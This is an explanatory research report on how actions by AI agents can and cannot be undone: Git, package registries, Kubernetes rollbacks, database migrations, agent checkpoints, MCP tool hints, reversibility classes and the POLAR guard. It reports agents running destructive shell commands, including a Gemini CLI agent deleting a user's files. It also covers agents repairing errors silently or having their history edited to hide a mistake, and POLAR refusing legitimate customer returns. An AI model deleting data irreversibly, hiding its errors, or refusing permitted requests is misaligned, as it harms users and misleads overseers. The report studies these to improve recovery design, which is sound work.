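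Git purges old data only during housekeeping, which by default runs automatically when a repository (the folder where Git stores a project's history) has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 pack files. A small project may therefore keep abandoned commits for much longer than 30 days. But an agent that clears the log and prunes immediately to save disk space ends the recovery period for every earlier mistake in that repository.

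These periods don't apply to uncommitted work. Once lost, it is probably gone for good, according to the Git book. Wizard Zines, a publisher of programming comics, lists three commands that discard it: `git reset --hard`, `git clean`, which deletes files Git doesn't track, and `git checkout` with a file name, which replaces the file with another version. If someone had staged a file, meaning marked it for the next commit, Git has already stored its contents, so `git fsck` may find them, though without the file's name.

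An agent that has edited 30 files since the last commit can lose all 30 edits if it runs `git reset --hard` to undo one bad edit. A designer can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent `git reset --keep` instead, because that command aborts if it would overwrite a file that has uncommitted changes.

### Revert, reset and forced push

Developers can take back a commit in several ways. A revert adds a new commit that reverses the old one. A reset moves the branch in one person's copy back to an earlier commit. A forced push replaces the branch on a shared server with the version on the sender's computer, even if the server has commits that the sender's version lacks.

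| | Revert | Reset with `--hard` | Forced push |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Adds a commit to the branch | Moves the branch and overwrites files in one copy | Replaces the branch on the server |
| What it can destroy | Nothing | Uncommitted work | Colleagues' commits on the server |
| Who can repair it | Anyone who can add commits | The user of that copy, for committed work only | Anyone who still has the lost commits |
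| Window | No limit | 30 days by default | Depends on the server and on colleagues' copies |

Git refuses to start a revert while there are uncommitted changes, so a revert can't overwrite them. Reverting leaves the mistake visible in the history, which is usually acceptable for a faulty line of code. A revert is the better choice for commits that other people already have, and Git's documentation warns against removing them with a reset.

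A forced push is harder to repair because the person who made it may never have had the commits it destroyed. Suppose a colleague pushes two commits at 10:00, and at 10:05 an agent that last updated its copy at 9:00 force-pushes its own version. The agent's reflog doesn't contain the colleague's commits because, as Wizard Zines notes, repositories don't share reflogs. The server may have no reflog either, since Git leaves it off by default in repositories without working files, the usual kind on a server. The colleague probably still has both commits on their computer and can push them again. Atlassian gives the same reason for describing such a loss as not always fatal. If the colleague worked on a temporary machine that no longer exists, someone with access to the server's disk would have to search for the commits before Git purges them.

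The `--force-with-lease` option would have stopped the agent, because it makes Git replace the branch on the server only if the branch still points to the commit the sender expects. According to Git (2026), this check is easy to defeat by accident. If the sender doesn't specify an expected commit, Git compares the server with the sender's latest record of it, and many code editors update that record in the background. The check then passes even though the sender has never looked at the new commits. A tool for agents should therefore always specify the commit that the agent has seen.

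### When other people have a copy

Cloning a Git repository, or copying it to another computer, normally copies its entire history. In the Git book's example, a developer commits an archive of about 5 MB by mistake and removes it in the next commit. The archive no longer appears among the project's files, but everyone who clones the project still downloads it. To remove it from the history, the developer has to rewrite every commit since the mistake, and all contributors then have to move their work onto the new commits. Even then, the archive stays on the developer's disk until a separate command deletes it.

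Changing a repository can't undo the leak of a password. Suppose an agent commits a file containing the password to a company's database and pushes it to a public repository. Deleting the file in a new commit leaves the password in the history, where anyone can read it. Rewriting the history removes it from the company's repository but not from the clones other people have already made. The company can't find out who has a copy, so it has to replace the password. It should do this before cleaning the history, because the old password works until it is replaced. Replacing it doesn't undo anything an intruder has already done, so someone also has to check the database's access records.

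#### Withdrawing a published package

Developers also publish code as packages, which other programs download from a public registry. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, lets the publisher withdraw ("unpublish") a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After 72 hours, three conditions apply:

- No other package in the registry depends on it.
- It had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.
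- It has a single owner.

The time limit allows for somebody publishing by mistake and noticing quickly. The other conditions protect the package's users. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, explains that deleting a package with 50 downloads does less damage than deleting one with 5 million. But npm's rule about dependent packages doesn't count private programs. An older npm post describes a consultancy that has built its applications on somebody else's package for years. The registry shows no dependents because the consultancy never published those applications.

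Withdrawing a package version is irreversible. The publisher can't restore that version or reuse its number, and a publisher who withdraws every version of a package must wait 24 hours before publishing a new one. If an agent publishes version 2.1.0 with a bug and then withdraws version 2.0.0 by mistake, it can republish the old code as 2.1.1, but programs that require exactly 2.0.0 will fail.

For packages that don't meet the conditions, npm recommends deprecation, which leaves the package available but shows a warning to anyone who downloads it. On PyPI, the Python registry, and crates.io, the Rust registry, the owner can "yank" a release. New projects then no longer select it by default, but projects that already require that exact version can still download it. The owner can also reverse a yank. If an agent has published a faulty release, deprecating or yanking it is usually the better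 first step, because the owner can still remove the release later if the registry's conditions allow it.

### Rolling back a deployment

Deploying a program means putting a version of it on the servers where people use it. If the new version is faulty, operators can often return to the old one within minutes, provided they have kept it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running copies of a program across many servers, keeps records of earlier versions for this purpose.

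According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, the system replaces a program's running copies gradually. By default, it keeps between 75% and 125% of the intended number running, so a program meant to have four copies has between three and five at any time. If a new version can't start, for instance because someone mistyped its name, the replacement stops after the first copies and the remaining old ones continue to serve users. Kubernetes reports the problem but doesn't return to the old version automatically. The replacement doesn't stop if the new version starts properly but charges customers the wrong price.

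In Kubernetes, an operator or an agent can return a deployment to its previous version with `kubectl rollout undo`. Kubernetes keeps ten old versions by default, although another passage in its documentation suggests that it keeps them all. Rollback is impossible if the operator has set the number of versions to keep to zero, and a paused deployment must be resumed before it can be rolled back.

The window is therefore measured in releases, so its length in days depends on how often a team deploys. A team that releases once a month can go back about ten months, but a team that releases five times a day can go back only two days. An agent can also use up this history while trying to fix a problem. If it deploys eleven attempted fixes that all start properly but don't work, Kubernetes deletes its record of the last good version. Attempts that never finish starting don't have this effect, because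 Kubernetes deletes old records only after a deployment succeeds. The team can still deploy the good version as a new release if it has kept the packaged program elsewhere.

A rollback in Kubernetes restores only the template from which the system creates each copy of a program. Suppose an agent installs a new version of a shop's website and also reduces the number of copies from ten to two. The rollback restores the old website but leaves only two copies running, which may be too few for the evening's customers.

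Operators can prepare faster ways back:

- They can run the old and the new version side by side and direct all users to the new one. To go back, they redirect the users, which takes seconds, but they pay for two sets of servers in the meantime.
- They can send a small share of users to the new version first, which engineers call a canary release. If 2% of users see the new version and it fails, the other 98% never notice.
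- They can put a new function behind a feature switch, a setting that turns it on or off while the program is running. Switching it off leaves the rest of the release in place.

These methods limit how many people a fault affects or how long it lasts, but they don't undo changes the new version has already made to the data.

### Why old code does not bring back the old system

A release that changes a database's schema (the definition of its tables and columns) is called a "migration". It can leave the old version of a program unable to run, because that version was written for the old schema.

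Suppose a shop runs version 7 of its software, which stores each customer's name in a single column, "name". Version 8 uses two columns, "first_name" and "last_name". At 14:00 an agent runs a migration that copies the first and last word of each name into the new columns and deletes the old column. It then deploys version 8, which has a bug that leaves out the $5 delivery charge. By 15:00, 120 new customers have registered and 300 orders have gone out without the charge. The agent notices and rolls back to version 7.

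Kubernetes reports that the rollback succeeded, but version 7 looks for the "name" column, doesn't find it and shows an error to every customer who logs in. The shop was losing $5 an order before the rollback, and now it can't take orders at all.

| Part of the system | After the rollback | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Version 7 is running again | Nothing further |
| Delivery charge on new orders | Correct again in the code, but no orders get through | Restoring the "name" column |
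| "name" column | Still missing | Adding it again and filling it from a backup |
| Middle names | Missing from the current data | The same backup |
| The 120 new customers | In the database, but not in a form version 7 can read | Joining their first and last names |
| The 300 orders | Still $5 too low | Charging the customers again, or accepting a loss of $1,500 |
| Confirmation emails | In the customers' mailboxes | A correction, if the shop charges them again |

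The migration has committed, so only a backup can bring the column back. Restoring the whole database to 13:59, however, would erase the new customers and their orders. The quickest repair may be to deploy version 8 again with the delivery charge corrected. Engineers call this rolling forward, and it works only if somebody can write and test the correction quickly.

#### Expand, then contract

The shop could have kept the way back open by splitting the migration into steps, each of which works with both the old and the new code:

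1. **Expand.** The shop adds the two new columns and keeps "name". The new columns may stay empty, so version 7 can go on adding customers without filling them in.
2. The shop deploys version 8, which reads the new columns but writes each name in both forms. A separate job fills in the new columns for existing customers, and until it has reached a customer, version 8 uses the old column.
3. The shop waits until it is confident that it won't need version 7 again.
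4. The shop deploys version 9, which no longer uses "name" at all.
5. **Contract.** Once version 9 has also proved reliable, the shop deletes the "name" column.

If the agent now rolls back at 15:00, version 7 will have a complete "name" column that includes the 120 new customers. The 300 orders will still be $5 short, because the steps protect only the schema. If customers change their names while version 7 is running, the new columns will be out of date, so the shop has to fill them in again before its next attempt.

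Gradual replacement is another reason to work this way. While Kubernetes replaces the copies, both versions run at once and use the same database. A migration that deleted the column immediately would cause errors in the remaining copies of version 7, even if nobody rolled back.

With this method the shop sets its own undo window, which runs from the first step until the shop deletes the column. Kubernetes doesn't track that deletion, so it still allows a rollback to version 7 as long as that version is among the last ten. The undo record for a deployment should therefore list the oldest version that still works with the current database. An agent that deletes a column makes every version that needs it unusable, and an environment that models deployments but not the schema would not capture this effect.

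### Checkpoints in coding agents

Several coding agents now save the files they edit so that users can return to an earlier point. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each user message creates a checkpoint, from which the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. The program keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a copy. If an agent works for three hours after a single message, the user can't return to a point partway through those three hours, only to the start.

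Anthropic's documentation lists several changes that a checkpoint doesn't cover:

- changes made by shell commands, the typed instructions with which an agent can delete, move or overwrite files
- most edits by subagents, which are further agents that the main one starts for part of the task
- edits that people or other sessions make, unless they happen to affect the same files
- files that are links to another location, which the program skips with a warning

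The first of these gaps matters most, because agents use shell commands constantly. A checkpoint can restore a file that Claude Code emptied with its editing tool, but not one that it deleted with the shell command `rm`. The Gemini CLI agent that destroyed a user's files also used shell commands, so a checkpoint of this kind would not have restored the files.

Other products have similar limits. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents tracks only changes made with three editing tools. *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the documentation for the coding agent CodeBuddy, states that its checkpoints also exclude changes made by shell commands. Checkpoints in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, last only until the session ends and leave out files outside the working folder, according to Kiro. A user who finds a mistake after the session ends has to rely on Git.

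Anthropic describes checkpoints as a quick way to recover within a session and tells users to keep using Git for permanent history. A developer can combine the two by having the agent's software make a Git commit before any shell command that could delete or overwrite files. This takes about a second and protects the tracked files for weeks. It doesn't protect files that Git is set to ignore, which often include local databases and files with passwords. Committing those would put the passwords into the history, so they need a separate backup.

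## What can remain wrong after an undo has worked?

Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in a shared price list, and a colleague then corrects a phone number in the same file. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removes both changes. Whether this undo counts as a success depends on which of three tests one applies:

- The mistaken effect is gone.
- The earlier state is back.
- Correct work that people have done since then has survived.

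Returning a file to its earlier contents removes anything somebody added later, such as a phone number. A grader that compares the file with the saved copy would give full marks to an undo that lost the phone number and mark down one that kept it. The earlier state is the right target only if nobody else has changed the data. Otherwise, the target should be the state the data would be in if everything except the mistake had happened.

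### Experiments with files, databases and browsers

Waghmare and Sufi measured these outcomes separately. They tested three ways of undoing an edit in four scenarios on four short text files, for 48 observations. In 12 of these, the software could not save the original, so it withheld the edit and there was nothing to undo. The table shows the other 36. Each cell covers all four files, which never differed in outcome.

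| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore it only if the file is unchanged since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work erased | Undo stopped, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased | Undo stopped, later work kept | Undo stopped, later work kept |

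A three-way merge compares the saved original, the file as the agent left it and the file as it is now, and removes only the agent's change. If later edits overlap with that change, the merge leaves the file alone. This protects the later work, but the agent's mistake remains until a person fixes it.

A merge compares text without regard to its meaning, so if the colleague's new paragraph quotes the agent's wrong price, the merge removes the price from the agent's paragraph but leaves it in the colleague's.

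For Git and SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi ran six existing agent tools through 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. Several of the undos used a soft reset, which leaves the files untouched. These are six of the scenarios:

| Action and attempted undo | Mistake gone? | Earlier state back? | Later work kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit, then soft reset | Yes | Yes | There was none |
| Commit during an unfinished merge, then soft reset | Yes | No, the merge markers are missing | There was none |
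| Commit, a colleague's commit, then soft reset by one commit | No | No | No |
| New table, then drop it | Yes | Yes | There was none |
| New table, someone adds a row, then drop the table | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changed row, someone changes another row, then write the old value back | Yes | No | Yes |

Git uses the merge markers to record that the next commit joins two branches. Without them, Git records an ordinary commit, and the history doesn't show the merge.

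In the scenario with a colleague's commit, the undo removed the wrong commit. "Go back one commit" referred to the agent's commit when the agent made it, but to the colleague's by the time the undo ran. The reset took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. An undo record should therefore identify the exact commit or row to reverse. When Waghmare and Sufi made the undo check for later commits before resetting, it stopped and the colleague's commit stayed on the branch.

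The result also depends on what the tester counts as part of the state. In SQLite, dropping a table with automatically numbered rows left behind an empty internal table, so the database did not exactly match its earlier state. Few users would care about that, but small leftovers can mislead an agent that works from what is on the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to align text in a presentation. After an imperfect restoration, the alignment button still looked as if the pointer were over it, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

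In the browser tests, recovering unsaved text depended as much on how the page was reopened as on the browser. Waghmare and Sufi ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated them all with the same results. Chromium and Firefox could restore a plain text box in a reopened tab, but they lost the unsaved text when the tester opened the address afresh or restarted the browser. On test pages that had saved only the first of two edits, reopening the tab in Safari brought back the older draft. An agent that checked only whether the box contained text would then wrongly report a full recovery.

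These experiments can disprove a claim that an undo always works, but they cannot show how often undos fail. Waghmare and Sufi chose small artificial cases to test particular claims, without real users. Changes also came one at a time, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a colleague saved the file while the undo was running.

Agents' own repairs can fail in the same ways. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks and had various models continue from just after each error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 84 of the continued runs passed AppWorld's own check of the task, but in 40 of those runs the original error remained, in some cases a duplicate payment. When the models received repair instructions, they corrected 25 AppWorld errors, but in four of those runs they damaged other data.

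A correction may also not last. In another set of tasks, built from scripted requests, the agent corrected the error at some point in 84 runs with repair instructions, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. A grader should check the data both right after the repair and at the end of the task.

### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a mail server that can return to an earlier state without losing mail that has arrived since. It is meant for operators who have, for example, misconfigured a spam filter.

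1. **Rewind.** The system restores a snapshot of the whole server, including the operating system, from before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the cause, in whatever way the problem requires.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the deliveries and mailbox commands that it has logged since the snapshot.

The log records what users asked for rather than what the server did, because the faulty server may have carried out their requests incorrectly. Each logged command refers to messages by permanent identifiers, since ordinary message numbers can change during the repair.

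Replaying the commands on a repaired server can produce a different mailbox. Suppose the faulty filter let a scam message through at 9:00 and a user read it at 10:00. The operator rewinds the server at noon and corrects the filter, which blocks the message during the replay. The user then finds that the message they read is gone. Brown and Patterson call this an external inconsistency, meaning that something an outside observer saw before the rewind has changed or vanished after the replay.

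The system compares only what it showed users the first time with what it would show them now, so differences that nobody could have noticed don't count. It also ignores changes in order and new messages. If the faulty filter had blocked a genuine invoice, for example, the replay would deliver it, as the repair is meant to do. If a message that a user has seen is missing or altered, the system puts an apology and an explanation in the user's mailbox.

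Users may also have acted on what they saw. Someone who deleted a message because of its contents might have kept the version the replay produces. The system cannot determine this, so it is designed to cancel the deletion, notify the user and let them decide.

Rejected mail needs a different solution, because the sender may react to the rejection by phoning or by writing to another address. Brown and Patterson delay the final rejection notice, typically by four hours, and immediately tell the sender that the server will keep trying. During those hours the operator can correct the server and deliver the message. Once the final notice has gone out, a replay must not deliver the message.

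With 10,000 simulated users at peak load, rewinding half an hour of traffic took almost ten minutes. The replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so it would have taken about 23 more minutes. Meanwhile, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new deliveries waited.

Brown and Patterson expected users to accept changes that came with an explanation, as users already accepted notices from virus filters, but did not test this. They also did not try to take back mail that users had sent to other servers.

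### Kinds of residue

The apology notes cover what an undo record lists as residue. Residue takes at least five forms, and a program that looks only at the final data can fully measure just one of them, fees.

| Kind | Example | Can a program measure it from the final data? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A customer read the wrong price before the agent corrected it | No |
| Dependent work | A colleague copied the wrong price into a quotation | Only if the quotation is among the data it checks |
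| Elapsed time | A shop could not take orders for two hours | No, it needs the times of the mistake and the repair |
| Fees | An airline kept $60 of a refunded fare | Yes, if the data include the account balance |
| Lost trust | A customer now phones to confirm every price | No |

After an undo, the database may not show whether anyone read the mistaken price before it was corrected. A log of who opened the page helps, but it doesn't prove that they noticed the price. In a simulated environment, the designer also controls the customers, so the environment can record exactly what each of them read and did next.

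To find work that depended on a mistake, a program needs the data as it was just before the undo, because the undo may have erased that work. It also needs information about which changes depended on the mistake.

Zhai and colleagues leave time and computing effort out of their account of what to roll back because nobody can recover either. That makes sense when an agent is choosing its next step, since the hours already lost are the same whatever it does. A penalty for the original mistake should still include the lost time and computing effort. Otherwise, a mistake that took two days to undo would carry no larger penalty than one that took a minute.

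Fees are easier to handle. In their shop and airline tasks, Dokme and colleagues record whether the agent corrected the error, and separately record as "residuals" any price differences it cannot reverse.

Trust depends partly on how the agent behaves during the repair. In tasks with a simulated user, Dokme and colleagues count a recovery as complete only if the agent tells the user about its error, before or after correcting it. An agent that silently fixed a booking would leave the same data as one that explained its error, but the user might later discover the changes and wonder what else the agent had altered.

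Asking people does not yield a single scale either. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare written plans for recovering from harm that an agent had caused. An initial study found eight qualities that people valued, including speed, avoiding new harm, good communication and respect for the user's choices. In the main study, people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But agreement between two people judging the same pair of plans was only 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people prioritise. A designer who wants to include trust in a penalty must therefore decide whose priorities count.

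### Restoring the agent does not restore the services

Many toolkits can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a rewind restores the session's data, and the model no longer receives the later part of the conversation. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, developers are responsible for restoring any outside systems. If the agent booked a hotel room after the checkpoint, the booking still exists after the rewind, but the agent's context no longer mentions it.

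After an undo, the agent may repeat the action. LangChain warns that replaying from a checkpoint in LangGraph, its framework for building agents, resends requests made to other services after that checkpoint. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent duplicated an external action in all 10 trials where its checkpoint was restored, and in none of the 10 without a restore.

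Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured what happens when an agent's record and the data disagree. They paused AppWorld tasks just after an agent had changed a database. They then kept or removed the change and, independently, made the agent's record report success or failure. Two models continued from each combination and completed these shares of the tasks:

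| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is not in the database | 28% | 45% |

The models did better when the record was true. When the change had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs if the record falsely showed a failure, compared with 4% if it correctly showed success. The false failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which a restored agent's record would not normally contain, so a real checkpoint could have a smaller effect.

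The 28% matters for undo because it resembles what happens when someone restores the data without telling the agent. Claude Code lets users restore the files or the conversation alone. Restoring only the files leaves the agent with a record of edits that are no longer there, while restoring only the conversation leaves edits in the files that the agent has no record of making.

Editing an agent's history to hide a mistake doesn't help if the mistake is still in the data. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues left a wrong value in place and changed only the agent's history. When they edited the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, the share of remaining values that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful information.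 Much of that gain came from supplying the answer, so a note that only lists what was undone would probably help less.

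## How do current agent tools and test environments record reversibility?

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A developer writes an MCP server that offers tools such as "delete file". The agent's software, called the client, reads the list of tools and calls them for the agent. The list can describe each tool's effects with four true-or-false labels, which the standard calls hints.

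### The hints and their defaults

The definitions in this table come from Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*. The last column follows Model Context Protocol (2026), an article by the standard's maintainers.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation question |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy existing data, not just add to it | True | Show a warning before the call |
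| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Try again after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside people or systems, as a web search does | True | Treat the results as possibly untrustworthy |

If a tool has no hints, the client should assume that it changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. Under these cautious defaults, an unlabelled calculator looks as dangerous as an unlabelled deletion tool. Many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

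The hints have not changed since the November 2025 edition of the specification. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the 28 July 2026 edition as the latest, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), that edition's official change list, does not mention the hints.

A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it. The specification therefore tells clients never to base decisions on labels from a server they don't trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the standard's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use a label it can't trust. The maintainers chose to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. For firm guarantees, the maintainers recommend controls that work even if a hint is false, such as running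 the agent in a sandbox.

### What the hints omit

None of the four hints specifies which operation would reverse a call, who may use it, what it costs or how long it stays available. In Google Drive, for example, moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently are both destructive, because they remove something, and both idempotent, because repeating them has no further effect. The two calls would therefore have identical hints, although the owner has 30 days to reverse the first and cannot reverse the second.

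The destructive hint can even be misleading about reversibility. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could fairly mark the tool as non-destructive, even though the sender can't remove the message from a stranger's Gmail account. The open-world hint would show that the tool reaches outsiders, but it also applies to a web search tool.

Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists two *delete_email* tools by independent developers that delete messages permanently only in some cases. According to their Glama pages, both normally move a message to the trash. The tool in ronamosa's Proton Mail server deletes a message permanently if it is already in the trash, and has a single "destructive" label for both cases. The tool in imdeniil's mail server has no hints, and deletes a message permanently if it can't find a trash folder or the copying fails. Whether a user can get the message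 back therefore depends on how their mailbox is set up, which a fixed label can't show.

The word "idempotent" is also used inconsistently. In MCP, it describes a call that is safe to repeat, which can include permanently deleting a file. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that don't change the outside world at all. A designer who combined the two sets of labels without noticing the difference could class a permanent deletion as harmless.

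Developers can already add more detail, because MCP lets a server attach extra fields to a tool under the developer's own name. A company could publish a full undo record there. Ordinary clients would ignore it, but the company's own client could use it to, for example, remind the user of a deletion two days before it became final.

A fixed record would still be wrong for some calls, because data deleted through the same Google Cloud endpoint can be recovered for seven days in one storage bucket and not at all in another. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, sets up a group to consider such limits. One of the charter's open questions is whether hints should be able to change from one call to the next. The group can recommend changes to the standard but not make them.

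### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scale, Reversibility Classes, adds levels between "changes nothing" and "irreversible". The examples in the table are their draft ratings of real MCP tools.

| Class | When it applies | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | Read rows from a SQLite database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Someone has recorded the earlier state, the agent's user can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Make a Git commit | Act, then tell the user |
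| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Create a SQLite table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Unstage files in Git | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back or compensate for the result | Change rows in a SQLite database | Never act without explicit permission |

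A call's class can depend on its inputs. A tool starts with the class of its most serious effect, and a rule can lower the class for a narrowly defined kind of call, such as a preview that doesn't save the edit. If an input is missing or no rule covers the call, the higher class applies. The operator can also lower some calls to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but if saving fails, the original class applies. The operator may not do this for payments or for calls that give outsiders any information.

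Compensation and an undo window are optional parts of a record. The class itself has no deadline, so an R1 label for a file in the Google Drive trash becomes wrong once Google purges the file.

#### Comparing the classes with the hints

Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They rated 333 as R0 and 115 as R4, leaving 88 in the three classes between. For 481 tools they could also find the hints, which they converted into classes:

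1. A read-only tool becomes R0.
2. Any other open-world tool becomes R4.
3. A closed-world tool that isn't destructive becomes R1.
4. A closed-world tool that is destructive becomes R3.

No combination of hints gives R2, because the hints cannot express compensation. The two methods classified 118 of the 481 tools differently, or about a quarter. Sorting Waghmare and Sufi's counts by draft class shows where the methods differed.

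| Draft class | Tools with hints | Hints give the same class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 303 | 280 | 92% |
| R1 | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| R2 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| R3 | 39 | 3 | 8% |
| R4 | 98 | 73 | 74% |

Most of the agreement is on read-only tools. In the three middle classes, where an undo exists but has conditions, the methods gave the same class for only 10 of 80 tools. Going by the hints, 59 of those 80 fall in R4. A penalty based on the hints would therefore treat many recoverable mistakes as permanent.

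The hints can also be too lenient. Ten tools that the draft rates R4 have a read-only hint, so a client could skip asking the user for confirmation. If a client asked for confirmation for every tool rated R2 or above, switching from the draft classes to the hints would remove the question for 20 tools and add it for 41.

#### Why these figures don't measure accuracy

A difference between the hints and the draft classes doesn't show which is right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the classes with AI assistance and chose the conversion rules. The hints' designers never intended them to yield five classes. To find out which label is correct, someone would have to make the call and try to undo it.

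Sufi's later review has a similar limit. Its ratings matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases, but he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of them, so the matches can't show how often independent reviewers would agree. Some suggestions were also wrong. For example, the AI system rated a browser search tool R0 even though the tool has an option that makes it write a file.

The review shows that the definitions leave room for interpretation. The sample included all 31 tools rated R1 in the draft, but Sufi gave that rating to only two of the 148 tools. Notifications may explain some of the difference. Under the written rules, an edit that notifies a colleague keeps the class of the edit, but a stricter reader could rate it R4 because an outsider has now seen the change. A designer who wants consistent labels has to settle such cases before anyone starts rating.

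Finer classes also don't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often different policies would have required the user's approval in 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. Requiring approval before every change would have led to 1,895 requests. Their own system, which combines the classes with a check for data leaks, would have led to 1,904.

#### Showing recovery options to the user

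Users can benefit from such labels too. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that marks each action on screen as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore and flags effects that it can't compensate for automatically. Users can also list facts that must stay the same. For example, somebody who moves a briefing by a day can protect a settled flight booking.

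In a 37-person study by Yang and colleagues, participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat interface. The study replayed the same agent actions in both interfaces, which isolates the display's effect on people's perceptions but can't show whether the labels led to more successful recoveries.

### POLAR's search for a way back

POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system for checking tool calls, stores five kinds of relations between tools rather than a single label for each tool. Someone who knows the service writes these relations by hand, and POLAR tries to build an undo from them before the agent acts.

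| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool fully reverses the change | A pair of tools that switch one setting on and off |
| Bounded reversibility | The change can be reversed as long as a stated condition holds | Changing the bags on an existing flight booking |
| Compensation | Another call offsets the change but leaves a cost | Changing flights and paying the difference in price |
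| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something that nobody can replace | Spending a single-use travel certificate |
| External side effect | The result leaves the system | Emailing a certificate, or handing the customer to a human agent |

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR works in four steps:

1. It reads the current state of the data from the database and the calls made so far.
2. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for a way to reverse each one.
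3. It scores the whole sequence by its weakest step.
4. If the score is below 0.80, it replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

POLAR gives a proposal the lowest score among its steps. If an agent proposes to add a bag (0.99) and change a flight (0.855), the proposal scores 0.855 and POLAR allows it. If the agent adds an email, the score drops to 0 and POLAR refuses the whole proposal. Safe steps therefore can't raise the score of a proposal that contains a dangerous one. But one compensable step scores the same as ten, even though ten cancellation fees cost more than one.

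Bounded reversibility is the relation closest to an undo window. A developer could write the condition as "less than 30 days since deletion" if the data included the deletion date. But POLAR checks the condition before the action, when none of the window has elapsed, and it doesn't estimate whether the action can still be undone when somebody notices the mistake.

#### What happened on τ²-bench

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran each of six small and mid-sized models 150 times in each domain and compared the average reward with and without POLAR.

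| Domain | Models that did better with POLAR | Largest gain in reward | Largest loss in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.119 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.242 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.060 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest models scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These averages leave out the many runs that ended in technical errors. When Kang and colleagues compared only runs that finished both with and without POLAR, three of the four airline gains remained clearly above zero. Gemini Flash-Lite's gain shrank to 0.067, with a margin of error that includes zero.

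POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, which it treats as external side effects, and this probably explains the retail losses. A low reversibility score is defensible for these actions, since a shop that has refunded a customer can't take the money back on its own. But an agent that refuses a customer's legitimate request for a return fails the task. Low reversibility alone is a poor reason to block an action, because the user may want something that is hard to undo.

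It is also unclear whether the search for an undo produced the airline gains. In a separate set of runs with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues switched off every relation except exact inverses. Their airline rules contain no exact inverses, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Simply refusing changes might therefore have worked as well, since an agent that can't act will often succeed at tasks where nothing should change.

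These rewards measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm POLAR prevented. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell from the results how many damaging mistakes POLAR stopped or how many useful actions it blocked.

### How test environments handle delete, send, cancel and refund

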